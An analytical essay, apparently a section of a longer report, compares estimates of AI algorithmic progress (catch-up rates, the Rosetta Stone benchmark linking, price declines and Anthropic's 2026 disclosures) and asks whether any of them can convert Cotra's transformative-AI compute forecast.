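The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and a simpler method. It sets capability levels five points apart on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, it lists the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, then fits a line to show how fast the minimum fell.

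The median across levels was 16× a year. A mean on the logarithmic scale, using the author's own weights for each level, was 57×, which the author rounds to 60× in the title. After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20× a year for the near future, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

The results for individual levels range from about 2× to 30,000× a year. The highest comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, with a very large training run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute, a difference that clearly doesn't reflect a week of algorithmic progress. One commenter argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models with a reputation for using compute inefficiently. The author removed both and still got a median of 16× and a mean of 44×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Errors in the compute estimates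 are a more persistent problem. Because the method always picks the model with the lowest compute, an estimate that is far too low can set the trend, whereas one that is too high usually has no effect.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba give some support to a fast rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later with a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it used so many more tokens that it cost more to run despite being smaller. The saving in training compute was therefore partly offset by higher running costs, which a training compute requirement doesn't include.

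The author and the commenter also forecast how much less compute would be needed in September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model that had taken 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a year earlier. The author expected a 20-fold reduction, and the commenter, who thought the method unreliable, expected about 13-fold. They disagreed much more about the evidence than about the rate, and both thought 3× a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

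### Whether a catch-up rate can convert a forecast

Catch-up progress concerns capabilities that some model already has. The catch-up analysis gives several reasons it may be faster than frontier progress, which is the gain in efficiency of the most capable models. Developers can use a strong model to write training data for a weaker one, or train the weaker one directly on the strong model's outputs (distillation). They also know that the capability is achievable, and may know roughly how the first developer achieved it.

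Suppose the first model with some capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and a year later a distilled model matches it with 6 × 10^24. The catch-up rate is about 16× a year, but the second model was distilled from the first, so it still depended on more than 10^26 FLOP of training in total. The lower figure is the right one for predicting how soon smaller companies will have the capability. A forecast of transformative AI needs the compute for the first such model, because in 2025 there was no transformative model to learn from.

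Some catch-up gains remain in that case. Existing models can help write and filter data for a more capable successor, and a better training method may work as well on a new capability as on an old one. Distillation may also explain less of the gap than expected. Rosetta Stone left distilled models out of its main analysis and found a rate of 6× a year. Including them lowered the rate to 5×. This is weak evidence because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model.

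The table applies each rate to all five years.

| Estimate | Yearly multiple | 2020→2025 factor | 10^35 FLOP (2020) restated for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9× | 24× (1.4 OOM) | 4 × 10^33 |
| Rosetta Stone, k from all models | 2.7× | 140× (2.2 OOM) | 7 × 10^32 |
| Rosetta Stone, main estimate | 6× | 7,800× (3.9 OOM) | 1.3 × 10^31 |
| Rosetta Stone, best algorithms | 9× | 59,000× (4.8 OOM) | 1.7 × 10^30 |
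| Catch-up, median | 16× | 1 million× (6.0 OOM) | 10^29 |
| Catch-up, weighted mean | 60× | 780 million× (8.9 OOM) | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The last row is close to a contradiction. Training runs had already passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, so at 60× a year developers could almost have met Cotra's median compute requirement for transformative AI that year. Either the requirement was far too low or the rate doesn't apply to it.

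GPT-3 provides another test, and catch-up progress is the right measure for it. Training it in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At 16× a year, matching it in 2025 would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP, about as much as AlexNet used in 2012. By the 6ND rule, that is enough to train a model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens, which is surely too small to match GPT-3. At 6× a year, it would take 4 × 10^19 FLOP, enough for about 500 million parameters and 13 billion tokens, which also looks too small. So the catch-up rate probably didn't hold for the whole five years, even for capabilities that models already had.

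### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Outside researchers have to estimate how much compute the leading companies use, but in December 2026 Anthropic released some information about its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's pretraining loss curve. At almost the same time, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, which let a model become more capable with the same compute or less (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). He also wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

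McCandlish's account supports a fast rate of algorithmic progress but doesn't give a figure, which would require knowing both the algorithms' share of growth in effective compute and the growth in physical compute. If algorithms contributed half of the growth, they improved at the same rate as physical compute grew, which would be 4.5× a year if compute grew 4.5× but only 1.5× at a company whose compute grew 1.5×.

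McCandlish's remark about overestimates may matter more for the conversion factor, because the Rosetta Stone and catch-up analyses both depend on outside estimates of compute. The error cancels if outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, but if they overestimate it more for recent models, they credit compute with gains that came from algorithms. For example, if the estimates were accurate for one year's models but three times too high for models released two years later, the true rate would be 1.7 times the measured one, and a measured rate of 6× a year would correspond to a true rate of about 10×.

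The 10^26 FLOP figure covers single training runs, not the compute researchers used to find better methods. If better algorithms depend on large experiments, they may not keep improving at the same rate once compute stops growing.

### Why the fall in prices is not a conversion factor

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

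Putting 13× a year into the conversion formula would give a five-year factor of about 370,000, or 5.6 OOM. This would be a mistake, because the price of an answer depends on three things:

price per answer = FLOP per answer × cost per FLOP × the seller's markup

Cheaper hardware lowers the second term, and competition lowers the third. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 75× a year when a level of performance was new, but only 4.7× a year two years later. The markup may explain part of this slowdown. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition removes it.

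*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove these effects. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After restricting the data to open models, which many companies can sell, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices, it estimates algorithmic progress at about 3× a year.

Although that figure equals the common estimate for language models, it measures the first term of the formula, the computation needed to run a model, not training efficiency. Developers can reduce this computation by using more compute in training. If they halve a model's parameters and train it on four times as much data, each token takes about half as much computation to produce, but by the 6ND rule the training run takes twice as many FLOP. The price of using AI can therefore fall while the compute needed to train it rises.

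### Whether broad benchmarks answer Cotra's worry

Cotra lengthened her halving times partly because she thought progress on narrow tasks would overstate progress towards transformative AI. The Rosetta Stone estimate covers a much wider range of tasks than image classification, including mathematics, programming, common sense, computer use and video. Its main estimate is about twice the rate for predicting text, whereas one would expect a slower rate on this mixture than on any single task if improvements in one area did little for the others.

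A single capability number predicts most of the variation in scores on benchmarks with enough data. It also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons. There are exceptions, such as Claude models that do better than predicted at programming and worse at working out where a photograph was taken, but these are small compared with the overall trend. That one number predicts so much is evidence against Cotra's picture of separate abilities that researchers have to improve one at a time.

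Her other reason for caution was that researchers can't work directly on a transformative task. That reason still applies with broad benchmarks, because every benchmark is something researchers can measure and practise on. The 38 tests probably favour mathematics and reasoning, where a computer can often check the answer, and few of them resemble a whole job. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) praises the method of linking benchmarks but warns that many benchmarks are quickly becoming too easy, and calls for tests of "true generalization".

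The Rosetta Stone paper tested whether companies had tuned their models to particular benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results the companies publish than on others. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Even if it were real, it would equal less than three months of progress, or about a twofold reduction in compute, which is too small to explain a rate of 6× a year. The comparison doesn't rule out a bias that all the benchmarks share.

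One such bias comes from the choice of tests. The index behind the catch-up analysis gives a lot of weight to recent benchmarks in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Hardly anyone trained models for this in 2023, which partly explains why older models score badly. Some of the measured progress therefore comes from a change in what developers train models to do. If a transformative system needs those skills, the gain from starting to train for them is real, but it happens only once.

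A reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested instead measuring the cost of completed work, including failed attempts and human checking, and expected that cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. A similar measure for training would be the compute needed to produce a model that can reliably do a whole job, which is closer to what Cotra was forecasting. Judging by the available benchmarks, her halving times of two to three and a half years look too long, but the right rate for transformative AI could still be far from 6× a year.
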